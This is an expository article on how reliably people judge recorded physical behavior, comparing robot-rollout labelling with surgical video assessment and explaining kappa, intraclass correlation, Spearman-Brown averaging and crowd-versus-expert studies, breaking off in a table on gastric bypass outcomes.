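# How Reliably People Can Judge the Quality of Physical Behavior from Recordings

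## Recorded behavior, raters and the measures of reliability

Judging physical behavior from recordings means watching a performance after it has ended and assessing its quality. Surgical educators do this with videos of operations, and robotics researchers do it to train and compare the programs that control robots. A recording consists of the video and any other signals the equipment logged, such as joint positions. Researchers in several fields have measured how far these judgments can be trusted.

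*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from robotics of a comparison that is hard to judge. A person watches two videos of a robot arm moving a slice of toast from a tray to a plate and must say which attempt was better. In one, the arm picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it correctly uses a spatula but drops the toast.

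Each video shows a trajectory, or rollout, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The robot's policy is the learned program that chose its actions. A rater is anyone who scores, labels or compares performances, including surgeons, sports judges and crowd workers.

### What the verdicts are for

Engineers use these verdicts as success labels, as preference labels and as the data for ranking policies.

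A success label is a yes-or-no judgment of whether an attempt achieved its task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots share one policy. Operators reset the scene after each run and mark the run as a success or a failure. The policy learns to imitate only the actions in successful runs. For each failed run, the system takes the moments before the failure, finds similar moments in the successful runs, and gives those extra weight in training. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. If an operator mistakenly marks a failed run as a success, the policy learns to imitate that run too.

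Some labels have more than two grades. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,118 rollouts of seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks. One operator, who looked after three robot stations, labelled each rollout successful if it achieved the goal cleanly, suboptimal if it achieved the goal with a poor finish, and a failure otherwise. In the released files, only the rollouts labelled successful carry a reward. On the tool-insertion task, 97 rollouts achieved the goal, but the operator labelled 43 of them suboptimal, so anyone who trains on those rewards will treat the 43 like failures on the basis of one person's judgment of the finish.

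A preference label records a human or machine judgment about which of two trajectories is better. Developers usually use these labels to train a reward model, which scores behavior, and then use its scores to train a policy. In *CLIFT* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images or video with text and answers in text) proposes candidate scores for each step of a rollout. A small set of human preferences determines which candidates to keep, and the developers use the selected scores to train one reward model for all tasks. A mistaken preference in that small set can therefore affect tasks that the rater never saw.

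To rank policies, evaluators compare them directly, as they did at several universities for *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). Judgments collected for one purpose are also reused for others. *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, used RoboArena's human progress scores as training data.

All of this takes people's time, and robots can produce attempts faster than people can watch them. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check well, or often enough, without help. One such method, which CLIFT uses, is to judge a large amount of behavior from a small number of human verdicts, but any flaws in those verdicts carry over to the results.

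Many judgments of robots' behavior come from someone standing beside the robot, as in the work of Selvaraj and of Atreya and their colleagues. Unlike a rater who has only the recording, that person can lean over to get a better look.

### Surgery and judged sports as comparisons

Selvaraj and colleagues list their reliance on a single operator's judgement as a limitation of their data. Each rollout has only one verdict, so nobody can work out how often a second person would have disagreed. Researchers in other fields have collected second opinions for decades.

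Surgery has the largest body of such work on recordings, and robotics has nothing as well developed. Keyhole operations already pass through a camera, so they are easy to record. Educators have developed standard scoring forms, and the person judged may lose a training place or a license. Groenier, Brummer and colleagues, in *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*, found 247 documents, published up to 2016, that reported how consistently observers scored technical skill. Hospitals also record complications and deaths, so researchers can compare a surgeon's score with what happened to the patients.

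In judged sports such as gymnastics, diving and figure skating, a panel of trained judges scores the same performance at the same time, and the marks often become public. Researchers can therefore study many repeated judgements made by people who knew their marks counted.

Judging surgeons and gymnasts is a weak comparison for judging robots in some ways. Surgical raters and gymnastics judges have the same kind of body as the performers and often long practice in the movements they score, but no rater has experience of moving as a two-fingered gripper. The performers are also trained, so most of what these judges see is competent, whereas 73% of the rollouts in *Rollout then Recycle* were failures. Sports judging is mostly live, and a judge sees the routine once, from one seat, with video review reserved for particular disputes. The evidence from sport therefore bears more on judging movement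 in general than on judging recordings. The same statistical methods work for robots, but the reliability figures may not carry over.

### What a rater may have to answer

Raters in all these fields face one of three questions, and the answers behave differently.

Raters can be asked whether a recorded attempt succeeded, how good it was, or which of two attempts was better. Whether an attempt succeeded often does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a person with a gauge can check whether a peg is fully seated in its hole. To score how good an attempt was, a rater has to remember a standard and apply it from one recording to the next. Comparing two attempts removes the need for a remembered standard, because the rater can see both, but the rater must still decide what counts. Torne and colleagues point out that if one trajectory is faster and the other safer, the overall winner is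 unclear. When they let annotators name their own criteria for the toast task, 295 comparisons produced 41 different labels for what was being compared. A rater who must give a single overall preference has to combine all such criteria, and two careful raters may combine them differently.

Four terms describe how well the answers hold up.

Agreement is how often raters give a performance the same rating, or how close their ratings are. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between performances rather than from the rater or chance. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, although they describe different things. If all the performances in a set of videos are about equally good, raters may agree closely and still be unable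 to tell the performances apart.

Accuracy is how often a verdict matches an independently known fact, such as whether the peg was seated. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A surgical score meant to measure safety may be perfectly repeatable but instead reflect how elegant the operation looked. Many questions of quality have no independently known answer, which is why much of the research reports agreement and reliability instead of accuracy.

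### Agreement on categories: kappa

The simplest measure for yes-or-no verdicts is the share of recordings on which two raters agree. It is known to mislead when one verdict dominates, because raters then agree often even if neither is paying attention. For example, two people who labelled the *Rollout then Recycle* rollouts at random, each calling 73.4% of them failures, would agree on about 61% of them.

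Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the observed proportion of agreement and C is the proportion expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance can be defined in several ways. The most common version, Cohen's kappa, is calculated by assuming that each rater says yes at random, at the same rate as in their actual ratings.

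*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. One calls 30% abnormal and another 45%, and they agree on 17 of the 20, so the observed agreement, P, is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 for "abnormal" plus 0.70 × 0.55 for "normal", or 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

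The same 85% agreement can occur with a kappa near zero. For example, two raters might judge 100 robot recordings in which failures are rare. Both pass 84 and both fail one, while the first rater alone fails seven and the second alone fails eight. They agree on 85 recordings, but they would agree on about 84 by chance, so kappa is 0.04. Kappa is the more informative figure for anyone looking for failures, because the raters failed 16 recordings between them and agreed on only one of those. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, which shows the problem directly.

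A rater with an unusual threshold can also lower kappa. In the obstetric example, kappa across all five doctors is 0.45. One doctor called 60% of the traces abnormal, while the others called between 30% and 45% abnormal. Leaving that doctor out raises kappa to 0.75. Small samples add uncertainty. With five raters and 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67.

### Reliability of scores: the intraclass correlation

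With numerical scores it is tempting to correlate one rater's scores with another's. Four imaginary videos, scored out of ten, show what goes wrong.

| Video | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |

The correlation is 1.0 because B's scores rise and fall exactly with A's, but the two raters never give the same score. If the pass mark is 6, A passes video 3 and B fails it. For this reason, Groenier and colleagues consider correlation unsuitable for measuring agreement. They found that half of the reliability estimates for surgical rating scales used correlation or a related index.

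The intraclass correlation (ICC) deals with this by splitting the variation in scores into its sources. In the account that ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give, scores vary because performances differ, because some raters are stricter than others, and because a particular rater reacts to a particular performance in a way that neither fact explains. That last part includes plain random error. For a single rater,

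ICC = S / (S + R + E)

where S is the variance between performances, R is the variance due to the raters' differing strictness, and E is the variance left over. An ICC of 0.60 means that 60% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from differences between the performances.

In the table S is 6.67, R is 2 and E is 0, which gives an ICC of 0.77 in the agreement form. The consistency form leaves out R and gives 1.0. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency figure above the agreement figure indicates a systematic offset between raters. Consistency is enough if both raters score every video and only the order matters, because A's generosity then does no harm. Agreement matters if A scores one policy and B scores another, because A's generosity can then change which policy scores higher.

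The ICC also depends on how much the videos differ in quality. Suppose B still scores every video two points below A, but the videos are more alike, so that A gives 5, 6, 7 and 8 and B gives 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ICC falls from 0.77 to 0.45, although the raters disagree by the same amount as before. A reliability figure from one set of recordings therefore may not hold for another. For example, raters who easily tell a bad policy from a good one may show poor reliability on two good ones, even though their judgment is no worse.

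The ICC has several forms. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), the basis for most later guidance, distinguishes six, and *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten. The distinction that misleads readers most is between the reliability of one rater and the reliability of the average of several. For dogs' overall performance, *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reports an ICC of 0.879 for the averaged scores, which sounds excellent, but 0.325 for a single rater's scores.

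### What averaging does

Averaging helps because raters' individual errors partly cancel. If k raters score each performance, the error variance in their average is the single-rater error variance divided by k. Put that into the ICC and the result is the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability r of one rater:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

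If a single rater's reliability, r, is 0.60, the formula gives 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82, for the average of three raters and 3.6 / 4.0, or 0.90, for the average of six. The first two extra raters add 0.22, and the next three add only 0.08. Groenier and colleagues take 0.90 as the minimum for decisions with serious consequences for the person assessed, so meeting that standard takes six such raters. The dog-handling figures fit the formula if about 15 raters made up the average, and reaching 0.90 from a single-rater value of 0.325 would take 19.

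The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so whatever leads one rater to score a recording too high does not affect the others. Liljequist and colleagues state the same assumption for the basic ICC model. This assumption can easily fail when all the raters watch the same video. If the camera angle hides a gap beneath the peg, all six raters will see a seated peg, and adding a seventh will not correct the error.

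Suppose, for example, that real quality accounts for 0.45 of the variance in one rater's scores. Errors that all raters share on a given recording, unrelated to its real quality, account for another 0.15, and errors peculiar to each rater account for the remaining 0.40. The shared errors look like real differences between performances because all the raters make them, so the measured reliability of one rater is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, as before.

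| Raters averaged | Measured reliability | Share of variance from real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Measured reliability rises to 1, but the share that reflects real quality stops at 0.75, and no one could detect the difference from the scores alone. This follows from the theory's definition of a true score, which ten Hove and colleagues give as the average score a performance would receive from all possible raters. An error that all possible raters make is therefore part of the true score. Finding such an error requires checking the verdicts against a fact from outside the panel.

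Majority voting on yes-or-no labels works the same way. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all err on the same recordings, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single rater.

Low reliability limits validity. Under the standard model, a score with a reliability of 0.60 cannot correlate with any outcome above about 0.77, the square root of 0.60, however well the raters know what to look for.

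### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts contain no scores, so something has to turn "A beat B" and "B beat C" into an order. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a strength, written a for policy A and b for policy B, and makes the chance that A wins depend only on the difference between the two:

probability that A beats B = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

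A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are three to one. If B beats C equally often, the model multiplies the odds to get nine to one and predicts that A will beat C in 90% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. In this way, scattered comparisons produce one ranking. Reward models use the same equation, with a neural network computing a score for each trajectory. Training adjusts the network until trajectories that raters preferred tend to score higher.

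The standard model treats all comparisons as if they were made under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues object that this assumption fails when robots work on different tasks, because a task that is far too hard for both policies provides little information about either.

Rater error affects the estimated strengths in two ways. Suppose A really is better than C in nine comparisons out of ten, and raters give the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whichever policy is better. A then wins 74% of the verdicts. A still ranks above C, but the estimated gap in strength shrinks by about half, and it takes more comparisons to establish. A preference that raters share is more troublesome. If they all favor quick, confident movement over careful movement, the quicker policy collects extra wins. These raise its estimated strength, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong ranking look more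 certain.

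## How well surgeons and lay raters agree on surgical video

Surgeons who score a recorded operation usually use a form. Most forms are either rating scales, for scoring how well the operating surgeon did something, or checklists, for marking whether the surgeon did it.

### Rating scales and checklists

The best-known rating scale comes from the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), an examination that a group in Toronto developed in the 1990s. Candidates operate on animals or bench models at six stations, with a fixed time at each. Examiners rate seven general qualities from 1 to 5, using a form that defines a 1, a 3 and a 5. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) reproduces the wording. Under "respect for tissue", a surgeon who often uses unnecessary force gets a 1, one who is careful but sometimes causes accidental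 damage gets a 3, and one who handles tissue well throughout gets a 5.

The Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS) applies the same format to keyhole surgery. Its five items are depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. In the version printed in *Validation and reliability of Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills* (2016), a surgeon who constantly overshoots the target, swings wide and corrects slowly gets the lowest mark for depth perception. *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills* (2012) introduced a third scale, GEARS, for operations in which a surgeon moves robotic instruments from a console. It includes items for force sensitivity and control of the robot. *Global assessment of surgical skills (GASS)* (2023) points out that none of the three scales has an item that directly rates whether the surgeon operated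 safely.

A checklist breaks the work into steps, and the rater marks yes or no for each. For stitching a cornea, one item might be whether the needle went in perpendicular to the surface. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* uses a 69-item checklist to score how trainees set up a surgical robot.

*Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997) reports an early trial of the Toronto examination. Twenty residents (doctors in specialist training) took it once on live animals and once on simulations. Examiners filled in a checklist and a global rating scale, and gave a pass-or-fail verdict. Average reliability between raters ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Only the global ratings distinguished residents at different stages of training, even though checklists leave less to opinion. Moorthy and colleagues cite work by Regehr's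 group that found checklists less reliable than global ratings.

One plausible reason is that raters can agree on a checklist item that doesn't help them tell good residents from poor ones. For example, if every resident picks up the right instrument, every rater ticks that box for every resident.

### What 491 reliability figures add up to

Groenier and colleagues reviewed 247 documents containing 491 reliability estimates. Only 14 documents had enough detail for pooling. The reviewers calculated a kappa of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.89) and raw agreement of 84% from these 14.

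A pooled kappa of 0.78 is good, but it comes from a narrow set of studies. Eleven of the 14 documents covered only simulated operations, and the groups assessed were small, from 8 to 41 people. The pooled figure also excludes every ICC, the usual measure for rating scales such as OSATS. Groenier and colleagues left the ICCs out because they wanted the form that describes a single rater and counts differences in strictness as disagreement, and they knew of no way to calculate its standard error. The 0.78 is therefore weak evidence of how well two surgeons agree when they rate a real operation from 1 to 5.

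The rest of the literature gives less reason for confidence. Many of the estimates are correlations, which do not measure agreement. Only 14% of the estimates both measured agreement and exceeded the reviewers' 0.90 threshold for high-stakes decisions, and that figure counts every type of ICC as a measure of agreement. No kappa or percentage agreement for a rating scale reached 0.90. The reviewers found no clear statement of statistical uncertainty in 78% of the documents, and in 64% they could not tell whether the raters had received training. They concluded that the evidence supports using these rating forms to give learners feedback, but not to decide who may continue training or keep a license.

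Checklists had a slightly higher pooled kappa than rating scales in this review (0.82 against 0.79), but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and Groenier and colleagues warn against concluding that checklists are more reliable. Pass-or-fail verdicts had the lowest pooled kappa, 0.61, but the highest raw agreement, 100%. These two figures come from different studies, with two estimates for each, so they do not contradict each other.

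### How much of a score belongs to the surgeon

One recorded operation gives a training program only a sample of a surgeon's skill, because the same surgeon does better on some days than on others and some patients are harder to operate on. Generalizability theory extends the ICC to account for this by splitting the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source: the surgeon, the operation, the rater's strictness, a rater's individual reaction to a surgeon, and whatever is left over. Researchers estimate these components from existing scores and use them to predict how reliable the scores would be with more operations or more raters.

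In a simple case with three components, the formula is:

reliability = P / (P + V / v + E / n)

P is the variance between surgeons, V is the variance between one surgeon's own performances, and E is the variance due to raters. There are v videos and n ratings in total. The result is called a generalizability coefficient.

*Use of Generalizability Theory for Exploring Reliability of and Sources of Variance* (2021) found 44 studies that had applied the theory to medical and surgical skills, and pooled 39 of them. Differences between the people assessed accounted for 44.2% of the variance in scores (confidence interval 36.8% to 51.5%), and the pooled reliability coefficient was 0.65. Of the factors tested, only the type of form (OSATS-style scale or checklist) significantly affected the share of variance due to the person assessed.

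The 44.2% suggests roughly how many observations a reliable verdict needs. If the rest is error that averages out, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.80 after about five independent observations and 0.90 after about twelve.

Five people watching one video do not provide five independent observations of a surgeon. Suppose the surgeon accounts for 44% of the variance, differences between the surgeon's own performances for 25%, and raters for 31%. The 44% is close to the pooled figure, and the other two numbers are invented.

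| Scoring plan | Reliability as a measure of the surgeon |
|---|---|
| One video, one rater | 0.44 |
| One video, three raters | 0.55 |
| One video, unlimited raters | 0.64 |
| Three videos, a different rater for each | 0.70 |

Rating three videos once each gives a more reliable result than rating one video any number of times. Most of the pooled studies aimed for adequate reliability by using many performances and few assessors. They collected 35,284 assessments of 31,496 performances, so hardly any performance had a second rater, but each person performed more than seven times on average. Likewise, an evaluator with a fixed number of ratings learns more about a robot's policy by rating new rollouts than by rating the same one repeatedly.

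The number of ratings needed also depends on the operator's experience and the type of simulation. *Reliable Assessment of Surgical Technical Skills Is Dependent on Context* (2020) analyzed 3,574 assessments from simulated operations on the bone around the ear. Medical students needed five observations to exceed a reliability coefficient of 0.80, residents needed seven, and experienced surgeons needed eight. Cadaver dissection required two observations, compared with five in virtual reality. Better simulator graphics reduced the number from seven to four, which suggests that missing visual detail caused part of the unreliability.

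### Why published figures run from 0.5 to above 0.9

Some published reliability coefficients for surgical video ratings are near 0.5 and others are above 0.95, often for similar rating forms. Much of the difference arises because some studies report the reliability of the average across raters rather than of a single rater's score.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a new valid and reliable microsurgical skill assessment scale*, had 21 eye surgeons score eight videos of residents stitching a cut in a pig's cornea. The form has 15 items, each with five described levels. The ICCs ranged from 0.860 to 0.976, and the authors called the scale reliable. They state that these are average-measures coefficients, so each one describes the reliability of the mean of 21 surgeons' scores, and no examination would use that many examiners for each resident.

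Turning the Spearman-Brown formula around gives the reliability r of one rater from the reliability R of an average of k:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

The table applies it to three of Zhang's figures and one from *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety in 283 laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024), a study of gallbladder surgery that reported an average of two raters.

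| What raters scored | Raters averaged | Published ICC | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corneal stitching: microscope use | 21 | 0.976 | 0.66 |
| Corneal stitching: total score | 21 | 0.959 | 0.53 |
| Corneal stitching: depth of stitches | 21 | 0.860 | 0.23 |
| Gallbladder surgery: total score | 2 | 0.632 | 0.46 |

The two total scores looked far apart at 0.959 and 0.632. For one rater they are 0.53 and 0.46.

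Other studies found similar agreement. Gates, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?*, had nine surgeons watch six operations and rate each resident on several one-question scales. The ICCs for agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.47. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a valid and reliable pterygium surgery assessment scale*, reported higher ICCs, from 0.852 to 0.992, for 20 surgeons rating eight videos of another eye operation. They do not name the form of ICC, but their confidence intervals are those for the average of all 20 surgeons' ratings. The lowest item's 0.852 corresponds to an ICC of 0.22 for a single surgeon's ratings.

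The surgeons in the 2018 corneal study also agreed with their own earlier scores much more closely than with each other's, a contrast its authors do not discuss. Fourteen of them scored the same videos again three months later, and the single-rater coefficient for the total score was 0.946, while the reliability across different surgeons was only 0.53. A rater who is always strict will repeat a strict score, so this consistency is weak evidence that anyone else would give the same verdict.

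The published ICC also depends on the mix of videos, since the same raters get a higher ICC when the performances differ more in quality. Researchers testing a new form often choose videos that cover a wide range, as both eye-surgery studies did by sampling residents from different years of training. But the people who later use the form may have to choose between two residents in the same year. If the experienced surgeons were more alike in quality than the students, that could also explain why they needed eight observations and the students needed five.

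Items that are easy to judge also raise the reliability figures. In the corneal study, reliability was highest for microscope use and lowest for stitch depth. The microscope item asks whether the surgeon kept the eye centered and in focus, which anyone watching through the same microscope can see. A good stitch goes through about two-thirds of the thickness of the cornea, which is hard to judge from above. A total score that combines both kinds of item can look reliable even if raters disagree about the depth of the stitches that hold the wound shut.

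Asking raters to count events instead of forming an impression does not always improve agreement. In *A Novel ex vivo Snare Tip Soft Coagulation Model for Deliberate Self-Practice*, three raters scored each recording of a doctor trying to touch targets with the tip of an endoscopic instrument. The ICC was 0.82 for the number of correct hits, 0.74 for a general impression of control, and 0.71 for the number of incorrect hits.

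Two raters' error counts can also match by coincidence. In *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, two trained raters marked errors in operation videos. Because comparing totals does not show whether the raters marked the same errors, the researchers also calculated the share of all marked errors on which both agreed. If two raters each mark ten errors in a video but only five are the same, their totals match, but they agree on only 5 of 15 distinct errors, or 33%.

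### One safety check on 283 videos

The study by Grüter and colleagues involves a judgment close to the yes-or-no ones that robot evaluators make. Before cutting anything in a keyhole gallbladder removal, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to be certain which two structures lead into the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. Cutting the wrong structure can injure the bile duct, which happens in about 0.5% of these operations.

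A rater gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three criteria, and a total of 5 or 6 counts as a satisfactory view. Nineteen surgeons and 31 residents scored 283 full-length, unedited recordings of real operations, with one surgeon and one resident scoring each video. None of them had training in using the form.

The overall ICC was 0.632 in the text and 0.628 in the abstract. Raters agreed most on whether two structures could be seen joining the gallbladder (ICC 0.72) and least on whether the surrounding triangle of tissue was clear enough to be certain that it hid nothing else (0.50). These ICCs are also for the average of two raters' scores. For a single rater, they are 0.56 and 0.34.

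The two raters agreed on whether the view was satisfactory in 71% of the videos. Because each verdict was about equally common, they would agree in 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.42. The surgeon judged the view unsatisfactory in 133 videos, but the resident judged it satisfactory in 30 of these. Grüter and colleagues point out that bile duct injuries could occur in such cases.

They nevertheless conclude that residents assess the critical view as capably as surgeons. The data do not settle this, because no two surgeons rated the same video. If two surgeons would also agree on only 71% of the videos, the residents are as good as the surgeons and both are unreliable, but if two surgeons would agree on 90%, the residents are clearly worse.

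### Crowds and simple drills

Surgeons have little time to rate videos, so researchers have tried replacing a few surgeons with many raters who have no surgical training, hoping that averaging the ratings will cancel out individual errors.

In an early study, *Video assessment of laparoscopic skills by novices and experts* (2017), four novices and four surgeons scored 59 videos of a keyhole suturing drill on a five-point scale. The two groups agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.91, and their average scores did not differ significantly. Both groups named similar signs of skill, such as control of the instruments. The novices said they needed to see about 14 videos before they could grade with confidence, compared with 8 or 9 for the surgeons.

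Several studies with online crowds reached similar conclusions, mostly for short exercises on practice equipment. These exercises favor lay raters, who can see whether a peg moved smoothly or a needle slipped without knowing any anatomy. Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) add in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* that the novices and experts in these studies differed so much in skill that almost anyone could tell them apart. Such a wide range of skill would also make the crowd's scores look more reliable than they would be for surgeons of similar skill.

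### The prostatectomy study

Olsen and colleagues chose a harder task, removing a prostate with robotic instruments. They used simulator recordings of 15 surgeons: five novices, five experienced in robotic surgery but not in this operation, and five who regularly performed it. Each surgeon did three parts of the operation, which gave 45 videos, and the researchers kept the first five minutes of each.

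The lay raters were 149 volunteers from a Danish panel of patients, with a median age of 65. They received an explanation of a five-item version of GEARS and a short introduction to the anatomy. Each then scored ten of the 45 videos, for a total of 1,490 ratings, or 22 to 45 per video. Two surgeons who had performed 110 to 150 of these operations scored all 45 videos, after practicing on other recordings and discussing their scores until they agreed.

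The crowd's inter-rater reliability was 0.29. After each video, the volunteers said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes in 49% of ratings of novices and 52% of ratings of both the intermediate group and the experienced surgeons. The 25 volunteers with some health care education, mostly care workers and nurses, gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' scores than the other volunteers did.

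The experts did better, with a reliability of 0.61, but not by as much as their role as the "gold standard" suggests. Their scores separated novices from experienced surgeons, but did not significantly separate either group from the intermediates. Despite the joint practice, one expert tended to score several points lower than the other, which Olsen and colleagues acknowledge could lead to passing or failing the wrong surgeon.

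The methods section does not name the coefficient used for the 0.61 and 0.29, but the discussion writes the experts' figure as "α = 0.61", the usual symbol for Cronbach's alpha. If it is alpha, 0.61 is the reliability of the two experts' combined score, and the reliability of one expert's score would be about 0.44. Differences in strictness also don't affect alpha, so the gap of several points between the experts would not have lowered it.

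### Why 22 to 45 ratings did not rescue the crowd

Whether the coefficient describes one rater or an average matters even more for the crowd. If 0.29 is the reliability of one lay rater, the average of 22 raters has a reliability of 0.90 and the average of 45 has 0.95, so another crowd would have produced nearly the same averages. But if 0.29 is the reliability of an average of about 33 ratings, a single lay rater has a reliability of about 0.01, and the individual ratings were almost entirely noise.

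The published averages help to decide between these readings, at least for one part of the operation. When the volunteers scored the five novices joining the bladder to the urethra, the videos' average scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points on a scale from 5 to 25. Disagreement among raters could hardly explain that much variation. Even if 30 people disagreed as much as the scale permits, with half giving 5 and half giving 25, chance would shift their average by a standard deviation of less than two points. The volunteers must have been responding to something they all saw in the videos. It had little to do with experience, because the novices averaged 16.0 on this part and the experienced surgeons 16.5.

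A shared error would explain this, because averaging cannot remove it. People who have never seen the operation may all be impressed by quick movements or a clean picture. The study did not record what the volunteers were looking at, so this is a guess.

The crowd may have judged skill somewhat better than the study's tests suggest. With only five surgeons in each group, the study could detect only large differences. The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because Olsen and colleagues tested the experts on their combined scores for all three parts and the crowd on each part separately. The crowd's published averages add up to 47.5 points for novices, 48.3 for intermediates and 51.7 for experienced surgeons, out of 75. These totals rise with experience, so the crowd's ratings may reflect skill weakly, though too weakly to support decisions about individual surgeons.

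### Real operations and commercial crowds

*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a crowd could judge recordings of real operations to remove part of the esophagus. The researchers cut eight recordings, each about three and a half hours long, into 64 clips of up to ten minutes. At least 30 lay raters and two specialists scored each clip using GOALS without its autonomy item, because the recordings had no sound.

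The crowd produced 1,984 ratings in less than two days, while the nine specialists took three and a half months to score their clips and the full recordings. Both groups gave an average score of 14.34 out of 20, but they did not give the high scores to the same clips. The ICC between the crowd's and the specialists' averages was 0.18 for clips. For whole operations it was 0.42, but with only eight operations, the confidence interval was wide enough to include zero.

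The specialists' mean scores for the clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's from 12.8 to 15.6. Averaging explains some of this difference, because the mean of 31 scores varies less by chance than the mean of two. But the crowd's range of 2.8 points is close to what chance alone could produce. If individual lay scores had a standard deviation of three points, the crowd's mean scores for 64 identical clips would span about 2.5 points. Unlike the volunteers who watched the simulated bladder join, these raters may have had almost no common opinion about which clips were better.

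Ketel and colleagues also compared the clip scores with a detailed assessment of the full recordings. The specialists' clip scores correlated with that assessment at 0.76 and the crowd's at 0.19. The specialists' correlation is probably inflated because the same two people scored both the clips and the full recording of each operation, and it does not show that other specialists would have agreed with them. The specialists' scores were also not clearly related to how many of these operations the team had done. These comparisons do not test whether the scores predict patient outcomes.

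The crowd in that study came from C-SATS, a company that sells assessments of surgical video. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, tested the company's service on 70 recordings of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs. The 48 participants ranged from senior residents to practicing surgeons. Trainees' average GEARS scores were 20.21 for gallbladder removal and 20.45 for hernia repair, compared with 20.25 and 20.46 for practicing surgeons.

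The company told the researchers that its inter-rater reliability was above 0.9 in all cases, but it did not disclose the data. The figure could be an average over many raters, or it could reflect high agreement because nearly everyone receives about four out of five on every item. In either case, it could be that high even if scores barely differed between surgeons. The standard deviation across all participants was below half a point.

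The scores were somewhat informative because they rose with the number of operations a surgeon had performed. The correlation was 0.65 for gallbladder removal and 0.54 for hernia repair. The relation was strong among practicing surgeons, but Laverty and colleagues found no significant correlation among residents and fellows, whose skill a training program most needs to measure.

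## Whether video ratings of surgeons predict patient outcomes

Comparing ratings with patient outcomes can reveal a mistake that all the raters make, which would not show up as disagreement between them. If highly rated surgeons have fewer patients who bleed or die, the ratings contain some information about how safely surgeons operate.

Patient outcomes are a noisy test of video ratings, because a frail patient can do badly after a flawless operation. Researchers partly correct for this with risk adjustment, in which they predict each patient's chance of a complication from age, illnesses and similar facts, then compare the surgeon's results with the prediction. Chance remains a problem, especially for the worst outcomes. According to an interview in Knowable Magazine, deaths after many complex operations are so rare that almost no surgeon can be distinguished from the average. For example,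 a surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a death rate of 0.26% loses a patient about once every four years. Video ratings are attractive because they don't require such a wait, but testing whether they predict outcomes takes thousands of patients.

### The Michigan gastric bypass study

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of whether video ratings of surgeons predict patient outcomes. Bariatric surgery is surgery for weight loss, such as gastric bypass, in which the surgeon makes a small pouch from the top of the stomach and joins it to the small intestine.

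Twenty Michigan surgeons each chose one video of themselves performing a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know who was operating, rated an edited version of each video from 1 to 5 on a modified OSATS scale. The surgeons' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then took the results of 10,343 patients from a statewide registry, which outside auditors check, and compared the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons with the highest-rated quarter.

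| Outcome after gastric bypass | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Another operation needed | 3.4% | 1.6% |
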